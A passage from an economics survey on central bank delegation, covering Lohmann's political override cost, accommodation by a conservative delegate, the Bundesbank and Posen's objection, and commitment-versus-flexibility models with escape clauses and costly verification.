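In Lohmann's model, the delegate's accommodation removes the jump in inflation. At the value of A where accommodation begins, the principal is indifferent between accepting the delegate's own choice and overruling it, so the delegate's concession starts at zero. Inflation is therefore a continuous function of A, with a slope of 1/(2 + b) up to that point and 1/2 beyond it.

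This rules out a second equilibrium. If people expect one more unit of inflation, A rises by one unit whatever the shock, and the delegate raises inflation by at most half a unit, so average inflation also rises by at most half a unit. Two different expectations cannot both be correct, because the average inflation rates they lead to would differ by at most half as much as the expectations do. The argument holds for any b, any c and any distribution of shocks. A different weight on output in the principal's loss would change the upper slope but keep it below 1.

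Suppose c = 0.24 and people initially expect inflation of 1, as under discretion. Inflation then averages 0.69. If people next expect 0.69, it averages 0.53. As expectations keep adjusting in this way, average inflation falls to 0.45 and eventually settles at 0.38, so a scare about inflation fades without the principal doing anything. The override produces a loss of 2.99 with a cost of only 0.24, whereas the fixed rule is safe only with a cost above 2 and then produces a loss of 3.05.

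### How precisely the principal must choose

Mihov and Sibert accept Lohmann's result that an override improves on both an ordinary conservative banker and one who shares society's preferences. They object that the result depends on the "implausible assumption" that a government can choose the delegate's preferences and the override cost precisely. They add that people must believe the government would intervene in a crisis if the bank did too little, but would hold back in normal times.

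The example leaves more room for error than this suggests. With b = 2, any c between about 0.07 and 3.3 produces a smaller loss than the best delegate without an override. Mistakes about b also matter little if the delegate turns out too strict. With c fixed at 0.24, every delegate from b = 2 upward gives a loss of 2.99, because a stricter one accommodates in ordinary years too. A softer delegate gives a larger loss, 3.13 at b = 1. The two beliefs both follow from c, because a government that really loses 0.24 by overriding will hold back in ordinary years and intervene after extreme shocks without any further promise.

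A change in the temptation is more dangerous. If k rose from 1 to 1.5, the ordinary temptation would rise from 0.24 to 0.54. With c still at 0.24, the expected loss would be 4.86, worse than the 4.75 for the same delegate with no override. With c = 2, it would be 4.62. A principal unsure how strong its temptation will be should therefore err on the side of setting the cost too high.

In Lohmann's model, the government chooses b to minimise society's loss. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) instead ask whether a government that chooses a central banker to maximise its own chances of re-election would still appoint someone suitably strict. If electoral motives led it to choose too soft a delegate, the override could not correct this, because it only pulls policy toward the principal.

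Some evidence suggests that strict delegates make output losses worse after large shocks. Debelle and Fischer compared recessions in rich countries since the 1960s and found larger output losses where the central bank was more independent. In the early 1980s, Germany lost 3.56 percent of GDP for each percentage point by which it reduced inflation, while the United States lost 1.83 percent. Debelle and Fischer conclude that a central bank can be too independent, but they note another possible reason for the pattern. Prices may respond less to a given fall in output in countries with a more credible bank, so reducing inflation there would require a larger loss of output whatever the bank's preferences. Countries with more variable inflation also had more variable output, although Rogoff's model predicts the opposite for countries that face similar shocks.

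Mihov and Sibert's own proposal has no override. Two policymakers serve overlapping terms of two periods each. Some policymakers are hawks, who always vote for zero inflation, and the rest are doves, who want what society wants, but nobody can tell which is which. A dove in the first period of a term can vote like a hawk to gain a reputation for toughness, which lowers expected inflation, so that a later surprise takes less inflation. This is worth doing when the shock is small but often not when it is large, so the committee also tends to respond only to large shocks.

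The committee beats discretion for a wide range of shocks and mixtures of members, and the government does not have to choose anyone's preferences or step in later. The comparison with Lohmann is not quite fair, though. To keep their model tractable, Mihov and Sibert assume that society does not mind variable output as such, whereas in Lohmann's model a strict delegate is harmful because society dislikes variable output.

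### A cost that changes

Lohmann's c is the same in every year, whatever the reason for the override. A real political cost might well be lower in an emergency, when voters want the government to act. If c stayed at 0.24 in ordinary years but was zero after extreme shocks, the expected loss would fall only slightly, from 2.99 to 2.97.

The outcome would be worse if the cost of an override rose in an emergency, for instance because investors were already nervous and took the override as a sign of panic. A cost of 0.24 in ordinary years and 2 in extreme ones gives a loss of 3.17. If the cost in extreme years rose above about 7, the delegate would never accommodate, and the override would be useless in those years, which are the only ones that justify having it.

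The principal may also have less costly ways to get what it wants. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, argues that delegation does not improve credibility if the government can appoint a new delegate at any time at no cost. In Lohmann's terms, a government that can do this after people have formed their expectations has an override with c = 0, regardless of the legal rules on formal overrides. The relevant c is therefore the cost of the lowest-cost route. If a formal override costs 0.24 but a quiet replacement costs 0.1, the delegate must accommodate the threat of replacement, and the loss is 3.18.

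Jensen finds that a cost of reappointment improves outcomes that fall short of the best policy, but makes the best policy less credible. This is presumably because a government keeps its promises partly for fear of what would happen if it lost the public's trust, and delegation makes those consequences less severe. The finding does not affect the example, where each year is independent and reputation plays no part. But a government with a strong reputation to protect could gain less from an override cost than the example implies, or even lose by it.

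In 2013 Rozsypal thought the assumption that politicians can dismiss a central banker was becoming harder to defend, because central banks had grown more independent over the previous two decades. In 2026 Dziuda and Pflueger cited Turkey and the United States as signs that this independence may be more fragile than people once believed. If they are right, the cost c is still finite in countries where it had seemed almost unlimited, and central bankers have reason to take it into account.

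### A shock that only the delegate sees

Both sides in Lohmann's model see the shock, so the principal knows exactly what it would gain from an override. Geraats modeled a central bank that knows more than the government. In her model, inflation depends on the growth of the money supply and on how quickly money circulates. The bank observes both, but the government receives only an imperfect signal of the speed of circulation. If the bank lets the money supply grow slowly, the government cannot tell whether the bank is being strict or is offsetting faster circulation. If the government overrode the bank, it would have to choose a policy with less information than the bank had.

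The government therefore tolerates a wider range of decisions. In one of Geraats's numerical cases, the range grows from 2 units to over 5 when the government goes from seeing the shock perfectly to having no information about it. Some range remains even when c is zero, so lack of information alone can deter the government from overriding the bank. Uncertainty about the bank's aims narrows the range. If the government already suspects that the bank's aims differ from its own, it infers more about those aims from each decision and intervenes sooner.

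A central bank with little legal protection thus has a reason to be secretive. Geraats suggests that the Federal Reserve used secrecy this way from October 1979, when its chairman, Paul Volcker, began to target the money supply. Congress found it harder to tell whether high interest rates came from the Federal Reserve or from the markets, and was slower to object while Volcker brought inflation down.

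Her model also predicts that less independent central banks will be less open. Survey data from 92 countries are consistent with this, with a correlation of 0.43 between independence and openness. The correlation could also arise because independent banks have to explain themselves more. Geraats replies that a duty to explain should apply under any monetary system. Yet the correlation is only 0.26, and not statistically significant, in the 31 countries with fixed exchange rates, where the central bank has little discretion to protect, compared with 0.45 in the other 61. This difference is suggestive at most, because correlations this close could easily differ by chance in samples of this size.

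In Geraats's basic model, secrecy has no drawback for the government, which benefits from lower average inflation, but that government does not care about stabilising output. In the example, an unseen shock would raise the effective cost of an override in extreme years as well as ordinary ones, and a principal that could not recognise a +6 shock at all could not make the delegate give way.

### A delegate who misjudges the threshold

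The delegate must know c to accommodate, because c determines how much it has to concede. It can overestimate or underestimate c, and the two errors have different consequences.

Suppose that c is 0.24 but the delegate believes it is 0.1. The delegate then concedes too much every year, which raises the expected loss from 2.99 to 3.18. The principal never overrides, so the delegate never finds out that it had more room, and its timidity can last indefinitely. This is harmful here because c was already at the right level. If c were 2, a delegate who mistakenly believed it was 0.24 would reduce the expected loss from 3.17 to 2.99.

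Suppose the delegate believes c is 0.3. After an extreme shock, the delegate concedes too little and the principal overrides. This is no worse for the principal than exact accommodation, since it was indifferent between the two. The expected loss, including the cost of overriding, is still 2.99, provided people expect overrides only after extreme shocks.

But people might expect an override every year, and therefore inflation of 1. In an ordinary year, the principal would then gain 0.5 by overriding the delegate's own choice. The delegate would concede enough to reduce this gain to 0.3, which it wrongly believes is too small to prompt an override. Because the true cost is 0.24, the principal would override and set inflation at 1, as people expected. The loss, including the cost of the yearly overrides, would be 4.04. When c is between 0.238 and 0.5, any overestimate of c, however small, is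 enough to bring back Obstfeld's second equilibrium. The same happens if the delegate knows c but refuses to accommodate on principle. So a credible threat to override guarantees a single equilibrium only if the delegate responds to it correctly.

This second equilibrium would probably not last if the delegate were willing to learn, because each override would show that c was lower than the delegate had thought. A principal that does not want to rely on the delegate learning can set c slightly above 0.5. The principal would then leave even a stubborn delegate alone in ordinary years, whatever people expected, and the loss would rise only from 2.99 to about 3.02.

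A delegate may also be unsure of c without being wrong on average. Geraats notes that overrides could occur in her model if the bank were uncertain about the government's preferences, and they could also occur if it were uncertain about c. Suppose that c is either 0.24 or 2, with equal probability, and only the principal knows which. After a shock of +6, the delegate can set inflation at 3.34, which the principal will accept in both cases, or at 2.68, which it will accept only if c is 2. If the delegate chooses 2.68 and c is 0.24, the principal overrides it and sets inflation at 3.68. The delegate takes that risk because 3.68 is only a little worse for it than 3.34, and 2.68 is much better. After a shock of -6, it has less to gain from the risk and makes the safe choice. The principal therefore overrides about once in forty years, always to raise inflation.

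In Lohmann's own version an override never happens, so an actual override means that at least one of her assumptions has failed. A long period without overrides is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the delegate is accommodating as the model describes, that c is so high that the delegate can ignore the principal, or that a timid delegate is giving way every year.

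## Where the political cost comes from

So far, the override cost c has been a number that the principal picks before any temptation arises. In practice, a government that made its central bank independent by law can usually repeal that law, along with any penalty in it. *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen 1995) quotes Bennett McCallum's argument that if policymakers cannot commit themselves in advance, neither can a government and its central bank taken together. So the wording of the law cannot by itself keep c above zero.

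Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter*, considers three obstacles to breaking a commitment: physical barriers, transaction costs and political costs. A general who destroys the bridge behind his army creates a physical barrier to retreat. A country that uses the US dollar as its money relies more on transaction costs. Its government could issue a new currency and ban the dollar, but not in secret or within a couple of weeks, so prices would adjust before it could surprise anyone. An ordinary central bank has much less protection of this kind, since politicians can amend its statute, dismiss its governor or pressure the people who run it. According to Lohmann, politicians are deterred mainly by an audience cost, the punishment that voters, markets or other observers inflict on a politician who breaks a commitment.

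### Who notices and who can punish

In this theory, an institution binds a government only if someone notices a breach and can punish it. Setting up the institution helps because it shows many people at once what counts as a breach. A politician who only promised low inflation can later claim that reporters misquoted the promise, but one who dismisses a central banker for refusing to cut interest rates has no such excuse, and the dismissal will be front-page news. Lohmann compares the two cases to discussing marriage over dinner and saying yes in a church full of relatives.

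Voters can punish the government by removing it, wage negotiators by demanding higher pay to cover expected inflation, investors by moving their money abroad, and other governments by ending cooperation on unrelated matters. Threats from wage negotiators and investors are easy to believe because they only have to protect themselves, but the damage falls on the whole economy. Losing an election mainly hurts the politicians, which is closer to the penalty Obstfeld wanted, but it requires millions of voters to agree on what deserves punishment.

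Voters can punish a government most heavily but know little about monetary policy. If France ties the franc to the German mark, and German reunification then leads the German central bank to set interest rates that don't suit France, leaving the peg might be justified. Lohmann doubts that French voters would listen to the explanation, and thinks they would see only that their government had failed where the Germans had not. By contrast, hardly any voters know that a target for money supply growth exists. Trade unions, employers' organisations, banks and academic economists do follow it and can tell a sensible deviation from an opportunistic one, but they are too few to decide an election.

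In the example, the two kinds of audience do about equally badly when the delegate has b = 2. If an electorate inflicts a cost of 2 for any override, the delegate concedes too little after extreme shocks, and the expected loss is 3.17. If specialists inflict a cost of 0.1 in an ordinary year and nothing after an extreme shock, the delegate gives way in ordinary years too, and the loss is again 3.17. An audience that inflicted 0.24 in ordinary years and nothing after extreme shocks would reduce the loss to 2.97.

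Lohmann doubts that any single audience can be both powerful and discerning enough. The public in a small, open economy such as Belgium may be an exception, since exchange rates are front-page news there and people understand them fairly well. Elsewhere, a government has to assemble several audiences that watch different parts of the institution.

### Keeping some flexibility

A specialised audience provides flexibility by waiving punishment when circumstances justify a breach. The threat of punishment in other circumstances keeps the commitment credible.

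Accommodation provides flexibility even when the audience is less discerning, because the delegate gives way before the government has to overrule it. Lohmann calls this flexibility costless because the government never incurs the audience cost. That overstates the case by the standard of her earlier model, in which an extreme shock still leaves the principal worse off by c than under the policy it wanted.

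Lohmann's remaining device, described in *Sollbruchstelle* (2000), comes from engineering. The German word refers to a part designed to be weaker and cheaper than the rest of a machine, so that it breaks under stress and spares the expensive parts. Monetary institutions need something similar because nobody can list in advance the breaches that will deserve an excuse, and even a well-chosen audience will sometimes punish the wrong ones. The gold standard had no such part. Countries could leave it and return, but it consisted of one simple promise, so using that flexibility was extremely costly for their economies.

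### The Bundesbank and its audiences

Lohmann's main example is the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The public acted as a referee in open conflicts between the bank and the federal government, and was ready to punish a government that let inflation get out of control. The German state governments paid little attention to inflation but watched the bank's structure closely, because they appointed most of its council. A small group of specialists followed the monetary target, which Lohmann says the bank had announced every year since 1973. The bank regularly missed the target and explained why, and she finds that its reputation did not suffer.

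The missed targets fit Lohmann's theory, but the theory would be hard to refute with such evidence, because whether a miss looks justified depends on whether the specialists forgave or punished it. Her treatment of the International Monetary Fund has the same weakness. Borrowing countries often fail to meet their loan conditions, and she suggests that this may reflect either useful flexibility or the lack of an audience that cares. A fair test would need someone to judge which breaches were justified before seeing how the audience reacted.

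She also uses the Bundesbank to illustrate a part that breaks without doing much harm. In 1957 a partly centralised Bundesbank replaced the fully decentralised bank that the Allies had set up after the war. In 1992, after reunification, the East German states joined the system and the bank became more centralised still. The state governments resisted both changes. The federal government eventually got roughly what it wanted, after delays and at some political cost, while voters ignored the dispute and the economy was unaffected. These cases show that a central bank's structure can change without economic damage. They are less convincing as examples of a weak part giving way under stress, since the argument was largely about who would appoint whom. The monetary target fits the engineering idea better, because the bank often missed it with little harm and kept its reputation for low inflation.

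Scholars disagree about what protected the bank. Lohmann (1992), in *Federalism and Central Bank Autonomy*, combined a study of the two reforms with a statistical analysis of 1960 to 1989. She concluded that German federalism protected the bank's formal autonomy, and that its freedom in practice varied with party control of the bodies that could block a change. Vaubel, in *Comment on Susanne Lohmann*, replied that the upper house of parliament, which represents the states, probably could not have blocked a change. The Constitutional Court had remarked in an unrelated case in 1962 that the lower house could amend the Bundesbank law without the upper house's consent. Vaubel thought fear of the voters protected the bank. He dismissed a threat by Chancellor Helmut Schmidt in 1979 as a bluff that almost everybody saw through.

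An episode from 1956 supports Vaubel. *A State Within the State* (Berger and de Haan, 1997) describes how the German central bank began to raise interest rates in 1955 while criticising federal spending. When it announced another increase in March 1956, the government used its power to suspend the decision for eight days. In May the bank raised rates again, this time with the open support of the economics and finance ministers. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then told a meeting of industrialists in Cologne that he would discipline the bank and both ministers. Almost every newspaper sided with the bank, as did the financial sector and even small-business groups, and Adenauer gave in by the end of the month.

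Berger and de Haan call public opinion the most important limit on Adenauer's wish to control monetary policy, but Lohmann writes that the mass public played no role in the debate of 1955 to 1957. Her claim seems too strong, although it may hold for the narrower question of how centralised the bank should be. Berger and de Haan themselves attribute the survival of the bank's autonomy mainly to the unresolved dispute over federalism. Adenauer also had other reasons to retreat. He could blame the bank and his ministers for unpopular policies, and he had a poor chance of winning the next election, so he may not have wanted to weaken checks that would soon bind his opponents. The threat of punishment probably mattered in 1956, but one case is not enough to establish how much.

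The bank had helped to create its own public support by treating its rate increases as warnings to the government and making sure the press reported them that way. In a survey decades later, the Bundesbank scored 2.1 for trust and the federal government 0.6, on a scale up to 3. In Lohmann's model, the principal alone sets c, the cost of overruling the delegate. But a delegate that can win over the public can raise c itself, and it has a reason to raise it too high, because a higher c lets it concede less after extreme shocks.

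### Posen's objection

If audiences impose the political cost of overruling a central bank, the bank's formal independence may have no effect of its own. Posen argued that a financial sector opposed to inflation produces both an independent central bank and low inflation. He pointed out that reducing inflation causes more job losses where the central bank is more independent. Low inflation therefore hurts some people, who will try to reverse it, and declaring the bank independent cannot stop them. The bank needs a powerful group to defend it, and bankers are well placed because they dislike inflation, are well organised and already advise governments on monetary policy.

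To test this, Posen built an index of how effectively each country's financial sector could oppose inflation. A country scored a point if its banks could also deal in securities or insurance, since such banks would have more interests in common. It scored another if an agency other than the central bank supervised banks, which gave bankers fewer reasons to quarrel with the central bank. A federal system of government added a point, and a fragmented party system reduced the score.

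Posen first applied the index to 17 rich countries, decade by decade from 1950 to 1989. A country one standard deviation higher on the index had a legal independence score almost two-thirds of a standard deviation higher and annual inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. When Posen controlled for the index, legal independence had no significant effect on inflation. The same was true in a sample of 32 countries that included developing ones.

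Lohmann replied that economists had gone to two extremes. Rogoff in effect treated the political cost of an override as infinite, while Posen treated it as zero. She thought it "plain silly" to suggest that politicians could take control of the Federal Reserve on any given day. She added that governments had made great sacrifices to stay on the gold standard or in the European Monetary System, which would make no sense if leaving had no political cost.

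This is a good argument that c is above zero, but it doesn't show whether the institution or the society behind it is responsible. It also isn't quite fair to Posen, who wrote that neither political will nor legal powers could achieve stable prices alone. Lohmann's stronger argument is that people can use a formal institution to judge when to punish. Voters who dislike inflation may not react to a quarter-point cut in interest rates, but they will react to the dismissal of a governor. On this view, Posen's bankers are one of Lohmann's audiences, and the law makes them more effective. The two positions are now even closer. According to Central Banking's *Legal independence ‘not 100% insurance’, warns Posen*, he told a Bank of England event that every central bank takes its political environment into account, which is close to what Lohmann calls accommodation.

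Posen's results are also less damaging to Lohmann's account than they first appear. When he entered the parts of his index separately, federal countries had inflation 1.4 to 2 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference, while the measure of whether banks had common interests had no significant effect. Lohmann credits federalism with protecting the Bundesbank, so part of Posen's evidence supports her account as well as his. And if the text of a law is a poor guide to a central bank's real independence, an index of the bank's political support may predict inflation better simply because it measures that independence more accurately.

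Other tests have given mixed results. Berger and de Haan report that de Haan and van 't Hag found Posen's measures predicted only one of several indices of legal independence, although Posen reported that they also predicted the other three he tried. Debelle and Fischer accept that a national aversion to inflation could explain the link between independence and low inflation in rich countries. But they describe a study by Havrilesky and Granato that added measures of union power, left-wing government and the size of the public sector, none of which had a significant effect on inflation. More recently, in *ECB Official Argues For Central Bank Independence*, Alexander Jung, an economist at the European Central Bank, cited a study of 155 central banks over 50 years as evidence that independence makes a difference. On balance, Posen was right that a law achieves little without supporters, but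 he did not show that the law itself adds nothing.

### Whether voters and markets punish interference

Lohmann's theory depends on some people objecting if a government took over monetary policy. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, looked for such people in an online survey of about 1,500 Americans in August 2024. They first explained how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates and asked whether it should have more or less independence. About 30 percent wanted less, and fewer than 20 percent wanted more. They then told some respondents that the president would probably gain power if the Federal Reserve lost independence, and asked everyone again.

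This information raised support for independence by 24 percent of a standard deviation. Many respondents had apparently not considered who would take over. Among those who identified with a party, support rose by 44 percent of a standard deviation if they had read that the other party's candidate was likely to win the coming election, but by only 15 percent if they had read that their own candidate was. In the preregistered comparison, reading that one's own party was likely to win weakened the effect of the information by 13 percent of a standard deviation, while reading that the other party was likely to win made no significant difference.

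After Donald Trump won, DiGiuseppe and colleagues questioned 1,022 of their respondents again. Support for independence had risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans. Few of the other events in those three months would have moved the two parties in opposite directions. For *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025) ran a survey experiment on the day of Trump's inauguration and also found that political alignment shaped people's views of the Federal Reserve's independence and trustworthiness.

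If these attitudes affect votes, the override cost depends partly on who is in office. Lohmann wanted the cost to fall when an emergency justifies an override, but a president with loyal supporters could have a low c in an ordinary year, and one facing a hostile majority could have a high c in a disaster. The experiment doesn't show that anyone would change their vote over the issue, or whether people would excuse an override in an emergency, since none of the respondents read about one.

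Evidence from elections gives little support to the idea that voters automatically punish governments for political influence over a central bank. Dziuda and Pflueger (2025) report that in developed countries incumbents are more likely to win re-election where the executive has the power to appoint central bank governors. However, the finding is about having this power, not abusing it, and popular governments may be better able to obtain it.

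Governments may face a similar temptation to interfere in the choice of governor. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) found that economic growth rose at first after such interference, particularly if the new governor held unorthodox views about monetary policy. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the appointment was politically motivated and the governor was unorthodox. This resembles the response of Lohmann's discerning audience, which tolerates a political appointment as long as it doesn't threaten low inflation. But the early growth could win votes before the loss of credibility does visible harm, so a government near the end of its term might expect to gain from interference even if the economy suffers later.

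### How much of the cost a government can choose

A government has some influence over c through the institutions it chooses. Ordinary voters notice when it breaks an exchange-rate peg, at least in a small, open economy, while specialists notice when it misses a monetary target. Giving several bodies a say in appointments gives more people a reason to resist changes, as it did in Germany, and a duty to publish any override makes it harder to hide. The government doesn't have to set c very precisely, since in the example a wide range of costs gives better results than the best delegate without an override.

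Much of the rest comes from a country's constitution and history. Hallerberg's *Veto Players and the Choice of Monetary Institutions* (2002) relates a government's choice of monetary institution to whether voters can tell who is manipulating the economy. This is easy when a single party governs a centralised state and harder when several parties share power. No central bank law can change this. The European Central Bank borrowed much of its formal design from the Bundesbank, but Lohmann warns that audiences "do not necessarily travel well". Her view would also help explain why legal independence has been a poor predictor of inflation in developing countries, where governments have sometimes ignored the law without much consequence.

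A government that has made open overrides politically costly may still look for a less conspicuous way to get what it wants. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) uses biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to study how governments have chosen central bank governors since the 1980s. Appointments became more political, particularly after reforms meant to protect central banks from interference, and political appointments were associated with less independence in practice. There was a precedent in Germany, where Adenauer's side accepted the central bank's freedom to set policy under the 1957 law in return for more influence over appointments. Adenauer then used the law to replace the bank's leadership.

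## Who decides that the emergency is real

Voters and investors can excuse an override in an emergency only if they can tell that the emergency is real. The government often learns of a crisis before they do. It also wants the override, so it has a reason to exaggerate the crisis.

In the example, suppose that only the principal sees the shock, and that a delegate with b = 2 believes whatever the principal reports. In an ordinary year this delegate would choose inflation of 0.33, which is what people expect, but the principal would like 0.67. The principal can get 0.67 by reporting an adverse shock of 1.33. After a real shock of +6, it would report one of 13.3. A delegate who understands this will ignore all reports, including true ones, and set the same inflation every year. The expected loss is then 4.71, which is higher than under the fixed zero-inflation rule.

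An override cost helps because the principal must take a loss itself to act on its claim of an emergency. If the delegate sets inflation for an ordinary year and the principal can override it at a cost of 0.24, the principal does so only after extreme shocks. The expected loss is 2.99, the same as when the delegate sees the shock and accommodates. But the principal now overrides the delegate, and actually incurs the cost, one year in ten. As with a delegate who refuses to accommodate, a cost just above 0.5 would be safer.

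Laws that permit an override usually describe the circumstances that justify it. Mihov and Sibert object that nobody can define these circumstances precisely in advance. People will disagree about what counts as "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government can use the disagreement to override the bank in milder ones. A recession has no obvious beginning, unlike the wars that justified suspending the gold standard. The objection is weaker if the government incurs c whether or not it declares an emergency. Vague wording does the most harm when it gives the government an excuse that voters accept, because this lowers c.

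### A committee in place of a definition

Mihov and Sibert instead propose a committee of hawks and doves with overlapping terms, which does not need a definition of an emergency. The shock in their model is the size of the benefit from surprise inflation. When a hawk, who wants zero inflation, disagrees with a dove, the committee sets inflation at about 29 percent of the dove's preferred rate.

A senior dove is in the second half of its term and has no later period in office, so it always votes for inflation. A junior dove wants to pass for a hawk, but the committee publishes its votes, so a single vote for inflation reveals that it is a dove. The immediate gain from that vote grows with the square of the shock, while the benefit of a tough reputation has an upper limit. The junior dove therefore gives up its reputation after large shocks, protects it after small ones, and chooses at random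 in between. The loss of reputation works much like an override cost and makes a junior dove's vote for inflation a believable sign that the shock is large.

Whether the committee is the best arrangement depends on how variable the shocks are and on the mix of candidates. Mihov and Sibert prove that a committee with enough hawks beats a zero-inflation rule if the variance of the shock exceeds about 0.17, and that one with enough doves beats discretion if the variance is below about 1.83. They then calculated more exact results for members who care a good deal about the next period:

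| Variance of the shock | Better of rule and discretion | When the committee beats both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rule | At least about 35 percent of candidates are hawks |
| 1 | Equally good | Any mix, with 25 to 35 percent hawks the best |
| 1.5 | Discretion | At least about 40 percent of candidates are doves |

However, the committee doesn't reserve inflation for emergencies. If 30 percent of candidates are hawks, the senior member is a dove 70 percent of the time, so there is some inflation in at least seven periods out of ten. The committee removes the need to define an emergency, but because everyone in the model sees the shock, it doesn't help when only one party knows whether there is an emergency.

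An incentive contract for the central banker also avoids the need to define an emergency. Mihov and Sibert describe a proposal by the economist Carl Walsh, in which the banker is penalized in proportion to any inflation above a target and rewarded for inflation below it. In the example, a delegate who shares the principal's aims but loses 2 for each unit of inflation would set inflation at z/2, which is the ideal response, and the expected loss would be 2.80. The penalty rate is the same every year, so nobody has to rule on whether there is an emergency. But the government has to enforce the contract, and in an ordinary year it would gain 0.5 by waiving the penalty. Several economists have pointed out that the contract only moves the problem from the central bank to the government. Mihov and Sibert add that such contracts are hard to find in practice.

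### A minimum-saving rule

A person can face the same difficulty alone. Someone with present bias may want to lock savings away, but may later have a real need for the money that nobody else can check. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, modelled a person who divides a fixed sum between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. (In this subsection c is spending and not the override cost.) Before learning how urgent the need will be, the person values each division at

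theta U(c) + W(k)

where U and W are the values of present and later consumption, and theta is the taste shock, which is higher when present needs are more urgent. When the time comes to choose, present bias changes this to

theta U(c) + beta W(k)

If an outsider could verify theta, a contract could prescribe the right amount of spending for each value of it. Since only the person knows theta, all he or she can do in advance is decide which combinations of spending and saving will be available.

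An invented example shows what the best restriction looks like. Suppose the sum is 100, U and W are logarithms, beta is 0.8, and theta is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5. Planning ahead, the person would want to spend between 33 and 60, depending on theta, but when the time comes wants to spend between 38 and 65. No real need could justify spending more than 60, so it is clearly right to forbid that.

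The best limit, however, is stricter and caps spending at 55.6, so the person must save at least 44.4. Without it, the person would spend more than 55.6 whenever theta is above 1, and 55.6 is the right amount for the average need in those cases. The limit is therefore too tight when the need is greatest and too loose when theta is just above 1. Letting the person spend more in the worst cases would also allow more spending in the milder ones. Below the limit, the person chooses freely and overspends a little.

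| Beta | Minimum saving | How often the limit binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 27 percent of the time |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50 percent |
| 0.6 | 48.3 | 86 percent |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | Always |

Amador and colleagues prove that a simple minimum is the best commitment as long as the likelihood of a need doesn't fall too quickly as the need grows. With beta at 0.8, a need that is 1 percent larger may be at most about 6 percent less likely. Many common distributions satisfy this condition, and nearly all do when present bias is slight. If the condition fails, the person can do better by also removing some of the middle options. People who would have chosen those options must then spend either less or more, and most spend less if small needs are much more common than large ones.

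Amador and colleagues also apply the result to governments that value public spending more than citizens do, where the minimum-saving rule becomes a spending cap. The cap fits emergencies less well, because the argument for it relies on a known upper limit to how great a need can be. Without such a limit, it may be best not to restrict spending at all, as they show for one distribution in which very large needs are fairly common.

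### Penalties that destroy value

A rule can penalize an action instead of forbidding it. A fine gives money to someone else, but some penalties benefit nobody, and economists call these money burning. An override cost is money burning whenever the principal incurs it, unless it takes a form like the salary cut Obstfeld suggested, which returns money to the budget.

Money burning can be worthwhile, despite the waste, if it happens rarely and the threat of it restrains everyone else. Amador and colleagues found this in a case with three possible levels of need. If the middle level is very unlikely, a penalty attached to it wastes little on average and can help keep people with other levels of need to the right choices.

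The original results in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* ruled out a penalty on the greatest need, which is where an escape clause puts it. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected them by showing that money burning can be part of the best commitment with only two possible needs, and that it can fall on the greatest need even when needs vary continuously. So a principal may be right to accept a penalty for overriding even in the years when an override is most justified.

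Halac and Yared (2020), in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, reach a related result for central banks. In their model, a central bank faces political pressure to raise output, and only the bank knows how strong that pressure is. The best arrangement is a cap on inflation. If the bank breaks the cap, people expect high inflation, and the cap returns only after the bank has let inflation rise far enough. Later central banks carry out this punishment through their own choices, so no outside body has to impose it.

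Halac and Yared find that the best arrangement allows occasional breaches only if extreme pressure is unlikely enough. A tight cap then keeps inflation low in most years, and the economy rarely suffers the punishment. If extreme pressure were common, a looser cap that the bank never breaks would be better. In this model, breaking the cap does no good in itself, because political pressure doesn't change what is best for society. In the earlier example, by contrast, the extreme shocks are real, so the case for letting the principal depart from the rule is stronger.

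In the example too, an escape clause works better when extreme shocks are rare. Suppose the principal follows the zero-inflation rule but can drop it at a cost of 2, which society as a whole bears. With extreme shocks in one year out of ten, the expected loss is 3.05, compared with 3.80 under discretion. If they came in four years out of ten, society would bear the cost so often that discretion would be slightly better. The two arrangements are equally good when extreme shocks occur in about 38 percent of years.

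The penalty for an override could be a laborious procedure. Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives*, treat bureaucratic procedures as money burning because they require effort from the employee without directly benefiting the employer. Such procedures can be part of the best contract even when the employer can also vary the employee's pay. They are more likely to be worthwhile if the decision matters more to the employer than to the employee, which Ambrus and Egorov think fits the impression that large organisations are more bureaucratic. However, requiring such a procedure for an override would also delay the response to a real emergency.

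### Paying to find out

A principal who can check a claim has less need for a penalty. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study an agent who knows more than the principal but always wants to go further than the principal would like. The principal can verify the agent's information at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. The agent acts freely up to the limit. To exceed it, the agent has to request verification, and then takes whatever action is best given the facts.

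For an override, the government would be the agent, and the public or the legislature would be the principal. Suppose the government in the example must keep inflation at zero unless a verifier confirms an extreme shock, in which case it sets inflation at z/2. The expected loss is then 2.80, as under the ideal commitment, plus a tenth of the cost of each verification. This is lower than the 2.90 under the best costly override if a verification costs less than about 1.

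Halac and Yared find that as verification becomes more expensive, the principal may require it only for intermediate actions and allow both smaller and larger ones without it. Extreme actions can go unverified because they may be attractive only to someone facing an extreme shock.

Suppose that in the example there is no verifier and no penalty, but the government may choose only among inflation rates of -3, 0 and 3. If people expect zero inflation, the government would like 0.5 in an ordinary year, but 3 is much too high, so it chooses 0. After an extreme shock it chooses 3 or -3, as it should. The expected loss is 2.80, although a moderate shock of +1.5 gets no response. There is also a second equilibrium, in which people expect inflation of 2.85. The government then prefers 3 to 0 even in ordinary years, people's expectations prove correct, and the loss is 11.8, about three times as high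 as under discretion.

*Delegation without Priors* provides another argument for a gap between the permitted actions. He, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the principal has no idea how likely different circumstances are and wants to keep the worst possible loss small. Such ignorance is common with emergencies, since few have happened before. The best rule always permits one default action, forbids a range of actions just above it, and allows some discretion above that range. The limits of this discretion are partly random, so the agent cannot count on having it. When the agent's bias is half as large as the range of circumstances, this rule reduces the worst loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. A central bank law is unlikely to set limits at random, but it could easily include the gap.

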